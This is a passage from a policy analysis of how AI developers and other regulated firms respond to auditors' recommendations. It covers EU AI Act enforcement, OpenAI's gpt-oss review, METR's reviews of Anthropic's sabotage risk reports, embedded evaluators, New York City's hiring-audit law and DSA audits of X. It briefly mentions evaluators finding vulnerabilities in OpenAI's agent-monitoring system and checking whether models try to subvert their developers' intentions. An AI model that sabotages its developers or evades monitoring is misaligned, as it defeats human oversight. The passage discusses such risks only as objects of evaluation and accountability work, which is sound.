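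A slow procedure would also favour the developer. The four articles set no deadline for finishing an evaluation. If the Commission spent two months on information requests, two on talks and three on testing, its request for a stronger filter would arrive seven months into the procedure, when the developer might already have replaced the model. The Commission could still impose a fine, since it has five years from the end of the conduct to do so. First, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The draft set a minimum of 14 days, and CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks.

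The developer can then challenge the fine in the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. The judges would probably look closely at whether the Commission's experts had shown a serious risk or only disagreed with the developer about how cautious to be. The Commission can defend a careful evaluation more easily in court, though such an evaluation takes longer.

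The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest and the developer appears at first sight to have broken the Act. CCIA Europe argued that this goes beyond the AI Act, which it reads as allowing such measures only for AI systems (the products built on models) and not for models. The Commission kept the power. A developer that received such an order could raise the same objection in court, just as companies in New York could challenge a rule that went beyond the RAISE Act. If the developer won, the Commission would lose its quickest way to act on a dangerous model.

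Enforcement starts later for older models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) notes that special rules apply to models already on the market before 2 August 2025, and PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* reports that enforcement for these models starts in August 2027. The delay matters less for frontier developers, which release new models often, and it would not help the hypothetical developer, whose model is released in 2028.

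The Commission's power to act before a model is released is less clear. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, but Article 55 also covers risks that arise from a model's development. Euronews (2026) reported in July that technology companies dispute whether the rules apply before launch. If the rules don't apply then, the Commission could act on a weak filter after release, but might be unable to enforce an evaluator's advice to delay the release or better isolate the test environment.

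Euronews also reported that leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had so far preferred to have the UK AI Security Institute evaluate their models because it has no regulatory power. Their preference is understandable, since a bad result from the AI Office could lead to an order. But it means that some of the most informed outside evaluators have had to rely on persuasion.

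## What AI developers have done with outside evaluators' recommendations

OpenAI and Anthropic have let outside evaluators examine some of their work without any law requiring it, and a few of the resulting reports show which recommendations the companies followed. In the best-documented case, OpenAI acted on half of the recommendations. Most of the advice the companies are known to have accepted was easy to carry out, such as running another test or revising a report. There is much less evidence on what they do with advice that would delay a release.

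### The gpt-oss review

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and modify. Before the release, OpenAI researchers further trained a copy of the model to simulate what a malicious user might do with it. They measured whether the copy reached the "High" level of biological or cyber capability in OpenAI's framework, and concluded that it did not. OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio (a biosecurity nonprofit) and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method.

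OpenAI reports in the model's documentation that it acted on 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had labelled high-urgency but only 2 of the other 10. Among other changes, it added training data on faulty laboratory procedures, built a new test of the model's ability to spot such faults, and reported its results more clearly.

OpenAI published its reasons for declining the three remaining high-urgency recommendations. It expected little benefit from letting the model make several attempts at every test and keeping the best one. It thought a proposed comparison with its closed models would be uninformative, because those models rarely refused the test questions. It also declined to drop ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures, because no other test gave the same information. These answers seem reasonable.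 METR had asked for extra checks on ProtocolQA, so OpenAI was getting conflicting advice about that test. A law requiring developers to follow every recommendation would need a way to handle such conflicts.

The documentation gives no reasons for the other eight refusals. OpenAI later wrote that it had provided rationales for the recommendations it did not adopt. It had given them to METR in private, but it published only some of them.

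METR made 17 of the recommendations, and METR (2025) published its own count of what happened to them. OpenAI claimed to have adopted 9 of the 17, but METR's table adds up to 8. The difference is probably one high-urgency recommendation that METR considered only partially addressed, which was to set out clear criteria for deciding when a model counts as High. OpenAI listed the criteria as clarified. METR found that OpenAI had explained why it used ProtocolQA but had not published the criteria themselves. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risk, but it did not share them. (The totals are also hard to reconcile. METR's 17 recommendations leave five for the other two reviewers, yet its six high-urgency ones leave six. Perhaps another reviewer marked as urgent something that METR had not.)

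The disputed recommendation resembles Finding B, the weak filter, where the auditor had no pass mark to apply. OpenAI improved its measurements as METR had asked, but did not disclose what result would count as too dangerous.

OpenAI had also limited the reviewers to recommendations about testing that could be carried out within 14 business days. It did not ask METR whether releasing the model was a good idea. An earlier version of OpenAI's guidelines had included mitigations, but the final version did not. METR suggested one low-priority mitigation anyway, which OpenAI did not adopt.

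METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR says this did not change its conclusions. However, OpenAI asked it to remove a comparison of the disputed criteria in the published research paper and an earlier draft, so readers cannot see what OpenAI changed in the paper after METR's advice.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR reviewed a pilot report in 2025 and parts of Anthropic's later reporting in 2026.

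In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a model taking harmful actions on its own was very low, but raised several concerns about Anthropic's argument. Anthropic replied that it largely agreed with METR's review and with another by an internal team, but did not endorse every concern in them. It thought more time might have resolved some of the disagreements, but it published the report without waiting, and readers could at least compare it with the reviews.

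In the next review, of a report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, METR assessed the version of 11 February 2026 and then a revised version that it received on 3 March. METR (2026) said it expected the public report to be changed to match the revision, and promised another review if any differences affected its opinion. It also read the unredacted report and assessed whether Anthropic's redactions fairly balanced the company's interests and the public's. When audits begin in Illinois, the state's Attorney General will have no right to compare redacted and unredacted reports in this way.

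METR disagreed more seriously with a section on AI automating AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from this was very low for Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It was reassured partly by evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations. It also recommended that Anthropic improve its surveys of how staff use its models by using a larger sample and more detailed answer options.

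Anthropic was willing to revise its report, and METR then updated its review to account for the changes it expected. METR (2026) had no complaint about how Anthropic presented the evidence, but still thought the company's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

METR published these reviews in May, about three months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6. Its advice came too late to affect that release, though Anthropic could use it in its next report. The reviews did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a newer and more capable model.

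### Access, publication and proof of a fix

Two other cases involve security flaws, which are easier to define than an acceptable level of risk. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company improved its products after American and British government testers found weaknesses in them. This is OpenAI's own account, but it is easy to believe because attackers could have used such weaknesses against the company's customers.

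In the summer of 2026, the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks to test the system that monitors its AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI later told the evaluators that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

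The terms of these reviews varied a good deal:

| Review | Access | Control over publication | Did the reviewer check the response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, 2025 | A draft paper, details of the training data, test transcripts and a meeting with the researchers | OpenAI had to approve METR's account | Partly. METR compared the published paper with its recommendations |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report, 2026 | The unredacted report and answers to more than two dozen questions | METR published its own reviews and assessed the redactions | Yes, for the text. METR reviewed the revised report |
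| OpenAI's monitoring system, 2026 | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff | The evaluators published a broad summary. OpenAI could redact it, and they could not independently disclose the redactions | No |

METR also published a report on AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR gave each company a private report and let the company approve which non-public evidence could appear in the public one. Outsiders therefore cannot count how many private recommendations each company followed.

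Neither METR nor OpenAI mentions payment in its account of the gpt-oss review, so it is unclear who paid for it. METR has generally declined payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free model access and computing credits from them.

### Why the adoption rate is hard to interpret

OpenAI's 50 percent adoption rate for recommendations on gpt-oss gives legislators little evidence of how developers in general respond to auditors. The rate comes from one review of one model, and OpenAI chose the reviewers, the subject and the kinds of advice it would accept. Such figures also exclude companies that never invite evaluators or that forbid them to publish.

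A high rate of followed recommendations can also hide an important refusal. Suppose an auditor asks a developer for ten clarifications to a safety report and a stronger biological-misuse filter. If the developer makes the clarifications but doesn't strengthen the filter, it can truthfully say that it followed 10 of 11 recommendations, or 91 percent.

A low rate can be just as misleading, because some recommendations are poor. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is very hard to ensure that test results mean much outside the specific setting of the test. So a developer may have a good reason not to rebuild a product around one result. To tell good refusals from bad ones, outsiders need the recommendation, the developer's reasons and, preferably, the evaluator's comment. They have all three for only a few of the recommendations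 described here.

Most of the evidence on what developers did afterwards also comes from the developers. Of these cases, only the gpt-oss review has two public counts of the same recommendations, and the counts differ.

### The White House Accord

In the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to do more to fix problems than Illinois, California or New York law requires. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the main clauses. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring and work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Each also agreed to create an independent board committee to receive the auditor's reports and "ensure any issues identified are remediated".

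That last promise resembles a duty to correct, but the company decides how to carry it out. The auditor assesses whether controls "are operating as intended". For Finding A, the developer skipped a filter test it had promised, so a control clearly did not operate as intended. For Finding B, the developer could say that the filter stops 90 of 100 dangerous requests, as intended. If the board committee agreed, it could conclude there was no issue to remediate.

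The quoted clauses give the auditor no way to challenge that decision. They also set no deadline for a fix and do not require anyone to publish the report. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. The companies agreed to meet and set standards themselves.

The committee would still give auditors a way to reach the independent directors when a product manager rejects their advice.

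The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Until someone does, an official who wants to act on a broken promise might have to argue under consumer protection law that the company misled the public about its safety practices.

### Embedded evaluators

In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately promised to bring outside evaluators into the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator can notice things a visiting tester would miss, such as a skipped test or a manager overruling the safety team.

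Anthropic has gone further in carrying out the promise. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes tighter limits there:

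| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Agreed claims about whether models try to subvert their developers' intentions |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR | Only authorised employees whom OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest people |
| What the company can remove | Narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because it is unfavourable |
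| What the evaluator can say about removals | What kind of information is missing and whether the removal was justified | How the removals affect its conclusions |

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has reportedly agreed to follow the evaluators' recommendations or answer them in writing. But METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval, so it could probably report that Anthropic had declined its advice. Apollo's position is more awkward because it can publish important information from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the information, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

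The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The projects are short, the evaluators cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. If the hypothetical developer used the same arrangement, no evaluator would be responsible for making Finding A. Finding B would probably be out of scope too, because OpenAI's initial assessments concern models during training and internal use, while the biological-misuse filter guards against misuse by customers.

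OpenAI also acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower than METR proposed. METR wanted a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, but its first assessment will cover a single large training run. A developer can thus avoid some unwelcome recommendations by leaving certain topics out of the evaluation agreement.

Some of this may improve. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase and says they support its commitments under the Accord. OpenAI also plans to give Transluce information in early 2027 about how evaluation results influence decisions to release models. If Transluce can publish enough of that information, it would help show what OpenAI does with unwelcome findings.

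### Evaluators' dependence on developers

Some evaluators have a financial reason to stay on good terms with the developers they assess. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding. Anthropic would not pay these evaluators, but they would still depend on it for access.

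OpenAI discussed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before signing it as an evaluator, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. Goodfire turned down the sale, partly because it hoped to sell its technology to several AI developers. Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025. The main readers of Goodfire's work at OpenAI will be OpenAI's own researchers, which makes the work closer to consulting than to an audit.

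The "soft pressure" that Rif Saurous of METR described to California legislators is harder to see than a business deal. After an evaluator publishes a harsh report, the developer may take longer to grant its next request for access, or may invite a different group, without anyone having to make a threat. METR has some protection because Anthropic would attract bad publicity if it removed METR after a critical report, but a less well-known evaluator would have less. SecureBio, for example, is in a lower tier of Anthropic's scheme and needs the company's permission to publish.

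Employees may feel pressure too. OpenAI dismissed three people in October for violating its policies on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026) that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, staff who saw colleagues lose their jobs may be more careful about telling an evaluator that a test never took place.

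State officials could reduce some of the pressure on evaluators by assigning them to developers, as California's November report tentatively suggests. Researchers have tested a similar change with pollution auditors, and also changed who paid them. A developer could still decline an assigned evaluator's recommendations.

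## New York City's hiring-algorithm law: an audit with no required response

New York City has enforced an audit law for AI hiring software since 5 July 2023, while Illinois developers do not have to hire auditors until 2028. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the New York law, Local Law 144, as the world's first to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The tools it covers, such as programs that score job applications, are much simpler than frontier models, but researchers and state auditors have had time to study how employers responded.

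New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. An auditor is not independent if it helped build the tool or has a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least 10 business days before using it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law but does not approve auditors.

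### The impact ratio

The auditor's main task is to compare how often the tool selects people from different groups. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 60 of the men and 40 of the women. The impact ratio for women is their selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group:

0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67

The auditor calculates this ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, such as Black women. The law does not require a similar test for age or disability.

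US employment regulators have long used a ratio of 0.8 as a benchmark, called the four-fifths rule. According to *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), the federal guideline treats a lower ratio as evidence of "adverse impact", but only as a rule of thumb. The tool in the example would have had to select at least 48 women to meet the benchmark. When a group is small, one selection can change the ratio considerably. In one of the city's worked examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90.

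When a tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. That cutoff may have little to do with how the employer uses the scores. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers and 16 of them are men, women have a quarter of the men's chance of an interview, and the audited ratio is still 1.00.

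### A poor result and the law's demands

The department explains in its guidance that employers must have the audit done, but that Local Law 144 does not require them to act on the results. The employer in the first example can publish its ratio of 0.67, keep using the tool and still comply with the law. So could an employer using the tool in an example from the department's rules, which scores applicants for "culture fit" and has an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women, though the example includes only 12 Asian women.

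The penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, and Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. The city can also ask a court to order an employer to comply, a power not mentioned in the Illinois Act's penalty section. But a poor audit result is not a violation, so a court would have no obvious basis under Local Law 144 for ordering the employer to fix the tool.

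The tool may still be illegal under Title VII of the federal Civil Rights Act or the New York City Human Rights Law. Both cover disparate impact, which occurs when a practice that looks neutral disadvantages one group. A woman whom the tool rejected could sue under either law and use the published ratio as evidence. Under Title VII, the employer could respond that the tool measures something the job requires, but she could still win by showing that the employer had refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, so a private lawsuit or a complaint to the city's Commission on Human Rights is more likely than federal enforcement.

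Illinois regulates discriminatory outcomes more directly than New York City does. Since January 2026, an Illinois employer violates civil rights law if its use of AI in covered employment decisions has a discriminatory effect, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

Defenders of the Illinois frontier AI audit can fairly say that there is no agreed standard for how strong a biological-misuse filter should be. New York City's legislators had a well-known benchmark for hiring tools, a ratio of 0.8, but did not require employers to meet it. Small groups can distort the ratio, which is a good reason not to make 0.8 a strict pass mark, but it doesn't explain why an employer with a ratio of 0.67 doesn't have to give reasons for keeping the tool.

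### How the department's rules narrowed the law

The statute covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, but does not define "substantially assist". In its 2023 rules, the department limited the phrase to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other single factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way, such as a manager's decision.

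Suppose an employer ranks candidates by combining a tool's score with an interview. The employer needs an audit if the score counts for 51 percent of the ranking. At 50 percent, it needs one only if it also uses the score to overrule other conclusions. The software and any bias in it could be the same in both cases. The employer sets the weights, and neither applicants nor the department can see them from outside.

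The department's first draft, in September 2022, would also have covered tools that employers used to "modify" a conclusion. The final rule dropped that word, a change in employers' favour, though it also broadened the definition of AI. The department's guidance excludes tools for finding people who have not yet applied for a specific job. Gerchick and colleagues cite research on the public comments, which found that industry lobbying had shaped the definition of a covered tool.

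Employers had little reason to challenge the city department's rules, because the rules reduced the number of employers that needed an audit. But New York State's new AI office would probably face a lawsuit if it used a rule to add an audit to the RAISE Act.

### Few published audits

In autumn 2023, 155 students working with Wright and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5 percent) had posted a report. The sample came mostly from companies that had hired Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent shops, warehouses or restaurants. The students could also have missed some reports, and a follow-up survey of employers found two more.

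It is tempting to conclude that 95 percent of these employers broke the law, but the study does not support that. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for a missing document. One applies only to notices, which employers may send by email. The other six have different legal consequences:

| Why there might be no audit report | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It does not use an automated hiring tool | No |
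| It uses a tool but has decided that the law does not cover it | Not if it has applied the department's definition correctly |
| It uses a covered tool but has never heard of the law | Yes |
| It uses a covered tool and is still looking for an auditor | Yes |
| It has an audit but has chosen not to publish the results | Yes |
| It has posted the results somewhere hard to find | Possibly, because the summary must be "clear and conspicuous" |

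Outsiders can count the employers that posted an audit but not those that should have, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 267 employers, 14 posted audits. If only those 14 used covered tools, all covered employers complied. If 140 did, the compliance rate was 10 percent. Of the 26 employers that answered the survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another had stopped using such tools for New York City jobs but still used them elsewhere.

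Later research also found few audits. Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and by early November 2024 had found 116 audits, in 44 reports, covering about 2 percent of the Fortune 500. Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. In its summary of the research, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, reports finding only around 20 employers in the city that had completed and published an audit.

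### Results that employers kept to themselves

The published results look good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. But auditors in the companion interviews said that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall below that level. Several also said they had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the results. These are the recollections of people who sell audits, and nobody can check them against the unpublished reports. They are consistent with the case of one employer that removed its report before the study began. An archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the employer may have removed the report because it had stopped using the tool.

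An employer with a poor result has a financial reason to withhold it. Publishing the ratio of 0.67 gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination lawsuit, which could cost far more than the city's penalty for not publishing. The employer's lawyers might reasonably consider the penalty the smaller risk, particularly if the department is unlikely to notice the missing report. California's voluntary audits create a similar incentive not to request an audit.

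Published ratios can also be too favourable because applicants often do not state their race or sex. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.83. The auditor leaves out another 20 applicants, all rejected, who did not give their sex. If all 20 were women, the tool selected 50 of 120 women, and the ratio falls to 0.69. Gerchick and colleagues found that such missing data could often move a tool from one side of the benchmark to the other. Employers must publish the number of people left out, so readers can see how large the problem might be.

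### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the department enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called that enforcement "ineffective".

The department relied on complaints, many of which probably never reached it. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's general helpline, operators misdirected 75 percent of them. Complaints would be a poor way to enforce this law even if operators routed every call correctly, because an applicant who never received a notice may not know that software was involved.

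The department had also reviewed 32 companies' public postings and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same postings and found at least 17 potential cases. They attributed the difference to the department's failure to use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office. Some of the 17 may not be violations, since the Comptroller's staff shared some of the department's uncertainty about which tools the law covers. But the department still missed most of the cases that deserved a second look.

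The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. Interviews and demonstrations could help with null compliance, because officials can ask how much weight an employer gives a tool's score and find out whether the employer needed an audit.

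### Enforcement and legislation in 2026

The department has since become a more forceful regulator in general. *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, describes a growing budget under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists that he announced in September. In the autumn the department also warned businesses against harmful uses of algorithms, and WilmerHale lists Local Law 144 among the rules companies should check. The department's record $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash that month was about delivery workers' pay, not hiring software.

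The department's power to investigate hiring tools is less clear. Wright and colleagues write that Local Law 144 gives it no power to investigate proactively. WilmerHale says the commissioner can issue subpoenas, but discusses this power mainly in connection with consumer protection law. If the power extends to hiring tools, the department could demand an employer's weights and any audit the employer had withheld.

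The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees. The report could support a later amendment, but it does not oblige an employer to change a biased tool.

### Missing audits and ignored results

Most of the improvements under discussion would help with audits that employers never carried out or never published. They would do little about an employer that publishes a poor result and carries on:

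| Possible change | Would the city see more audits? | Would an employer have to respond to a poor result? |
|---|---|---|
| Better complaint handling and more inspections | Probably | No |
| Covering every tool that contributes to a hiring decision | Yes, and breaches would be easier to prove | No |
| A central public collection of audits | Perhaps, because missing reports would be easier to notice | No |
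| Written reasons for keeping a tool with a ratio below 0.8 | No, and some employers might try harder to avoid an audit | Yes |

The last change would work badly on its own, because it would give employers another reason to avoid the law, which they can do by lowering a score's weight from 51 to 50 percent.

Missing audits are less of a risk under frontier AI laws than under New York City's hiring law. There are only a few large developers, all well known, and Illinois requires each to send the state a redacted copy of its audit report, so the Attorney General would notice if OpenAI's did not arrive. Ignored results are a bigger problem for frontier AI, because a job applicant can at least use a published impact ratio in a discrimination lawsuit, but in Illinois no comparable law clearly makes a weak biological-misuse filter illegal before it has contributed to harm.

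## The EU Digital Services Act: platforms must carry out recommendations or explain why not

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates how online platforms deal with illegal content and other harms, requires the largest platforms to hire an independent auditor every year. They must either carry out the auditor's recommendations or justify in writing why they will not. They must also publish their answers, so outsiders can count the refusals. In New York City, by contrast, an employer can publish a poor audit result and never comment on it. X, formerly Twitter, declined about a third of its auditor's recommendations in 2024. The next year, it had a new auditor and no recommendations to answer.

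### From the audit to the written answer

The duty covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated as very large. Under Article 37, the auditor gives a separate opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each obligation that applies to the service. Unless the opinion is "positive", the auditor normally adds "operational recommendations", which are specific measures to achieve compliance, and may suggest a timetable.

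A single negative opinion makes the overall result negative. Google objects in its *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) that its auditor, EY, found it compliant with 331 of 352 obligations (94 percent) but had to give all five of its services a negative overall result. The objection seems fair. According to KPMG (2025), which audits some platforms, only Wikimedia received no negative opinions in the first round. The individual opinions are therefore much more informative than the overall one.

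The platform must adopt an "audit implementation report" within one month of receiving the recommendations. Article 37, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires the platform to take "due account" of the recommendations and set out its measures for implementing them. If it declines one, it must justify the decision and describe "any alternative measures" it has taken to address the non-compliance. The article does not define an adequate justification, and a platform that has taken no alternative measures can simply say so.

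The platform must send both reports to the Commission and its national regulator, and publish them within three months of receiving the audit. It may remove confidential or sensitive information from the public versions, but the regulators get the full text, unlike those in Illinois.

The European Commission has added a regulation on how to conduct the audits, with templates for the audit report and the platform's response. The response template has separate entries for planned measures, their timing, reasons for declining a recommendation and alternative measures. Holznagel (2025) points out in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that the regulation also requires auditors to analyse whether a platform's mitigations are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". DSA auditors therefore have a legal basis for judging whether mitigations are adequate, which an Illinois auditor mostly lacks.

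### When a refusal becomes expensive

Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, public health and children. Article 35 requires them to mitigate those risks. Like the duty to mitigate in the EU AI Act, this duty applies regardless of what a company promises in its own policies.

The Commission can investigate a suspected breach, order the platform to end it and impose a fine of up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $1.2 billion. The fine is for breaking the DSA, and declining a recommendation does not break it:

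| What the platform does | Has it broken the DSA? |
|---|---|
| Declines a recommendation with reasons, and its existing measures meet the underlying duty | No |
| Declines a recommendation with reasons, and its existing measures fall short of the underlying duty | Yes, it has breached the underlying duty, such as Article 35 |
| Carries out the recommendation, but still falls short of the underlying duty | Yes, for the same reason |
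| Ignores the recommendation and gives no reasons | Yes, it has breached Article 37, whether or not the advice was good |

This arrangement lets a platform decline a mistaken recommendation without penalty. But the Commission has to prove the underlying breach itself, which can take years.

If the Commission finds a breach of the rules specific to very large platforms, including Articles 34 and 35, it must use a stricter procedure under Article 75. The platform must submit an action plan for ending the breach. A board of national regulators has a month to comment, and the Commission then has another month to decide whether the plan is sufficient. The plan must include an independent audit of whether the platform has carried out its other measures, and it must name the auditor, so the Commission can object to the choice before accepting the plan. The Commission can also impose daily penalties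 on a platform that does not comply with its decision.

### X's answers in 2024

X's first auditor was FTI Consulting, which completed its report, X's *Independent Audit* (2024), on 27 August 2024. The company answered a month later in X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024), which goes through 37 items, each with a finding and one or more recommendations. X accepted the recommendations in 20 items, though sometimes only conditionally, accepted part of the advice in 3 and declined it in 12. Its answers to the other 2 are unclear. (In one of them, FTI suggested that platforms and the Commission discuss a problem with content that is illegal in several countries, and X replied that it was available to talk.)

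The 54 percent acceptance rate makes X's response look more balanced than it was. At least seven of the items received a negative opinion. X accepted FTI's advice on three of these, all about what to include in its transparency reports. It declined the advice on three others, which concerned protecting children, assessing systemic risks and mitigating those risks. The seventh was the item on cross-border illegal content.

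Some of X's reasons for not carrying out FTI's recommendations were good. For example, FTI recommended that X email advertisers when it restricted the monetisation of their advertisements, as well as notifying them in its advertising tool. X answered that the DSA does not require an email and that advertisers have to check the tool often anyway. Readers can compare the two positions and may well agree with X.

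X's answer on children was less complete. FTI had criticised X for accepting whatever age a user enters, and recommended proper age verification. X replied that the DSA does not oblige platforms to collect extra personal data to find out who is a minor, and that the Commission was still preparing guidelines. Those are serious arguments about age verification, but X gave no specific reason for declining FTI's other recommendation, to publish more information about online safety for children, which would need no personal data.

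### Waiting for the Commission

The most important recommendation that X refused concerned Article 35. FTI found that X judged its safeguards by the amount of prohibited content that its own systems had missed and users had reported. FTI found no other measure of effectiveness and concluded that X could not confirm whether its safeguards were reducing risk. It recommended that X define an objective for each safeguard, choose indicators, collect data and test the results.

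X wrote that it "does not intend to implement the auditor's recommendations and will await the EC's decision". X explained that the Commission was already investigating its compliance with Article 35, so the article's meaning was uncertain and FTI's findings might conflict with the eventual decision.

That reason is somewhat convincing for the more expensive recommendations in the same item. FTI also wanted X to verify users' ages and identify manipulated images, and the Commission might have preferred different methods. The reason is much less convincing for the basic advice on measurement, because knowing whether its safeguards worked would be unlikely to leave X worse off, whatever the Commission decided. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, also considers the investigation a weak excuse for ignoring the findings altogether.

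X used almost the same paragraph for five of its 12 refusals, and added a reason specific to the recommendation in only one of them. One of the five concerned its public archive of advertisements, which FTI said should let users search several EU countries at once. By then the Commission had already told X what it thought was wrong with the archive, in preliminary findings issued in July 2024. X could still contest those findings, but it had less reason to claim it did not know what the Commission wanted.

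A platform can also cite a pending investigation as a reason for inaction for a long time. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023, and Albert reports that the part on systemic risks was still open two years later. X had to comply with Article 35 throughout.

### A new auditor and no recommendations

X replaced FTI with the accounting firm BDO for the second round. BDO formed no opinion on ten provisions that the Commission was investigating, including the main duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks. It made no recommendations on the other provisions. X (2025) therefore had no recommendations to carry out or decline, and wrote "not applicable" throughout its implementation report.

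BDO explained that the Commission might have evidence or criteria that the firm had not seen. It was following guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry body to which EY, Deloitte and KPMG also belong. EY had used a similar argument to leave 14 provisions out of its first-round audit of Facebook. Albert thinks the auditors are also worried about liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

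Holznagel argues that the DSA does not allow auditors to skip a provision because a regulator is investigating it. FTI did not skip provisions under investigation, which shows that an auditor can reach a conclusion during an investigation. If the auditor gives no opinion on a provision, it makes no recommendation, and the platform has nothing to answer. By opening an investigation, the Commission can therefore end the platform's written answers on the provisions that concern it most.

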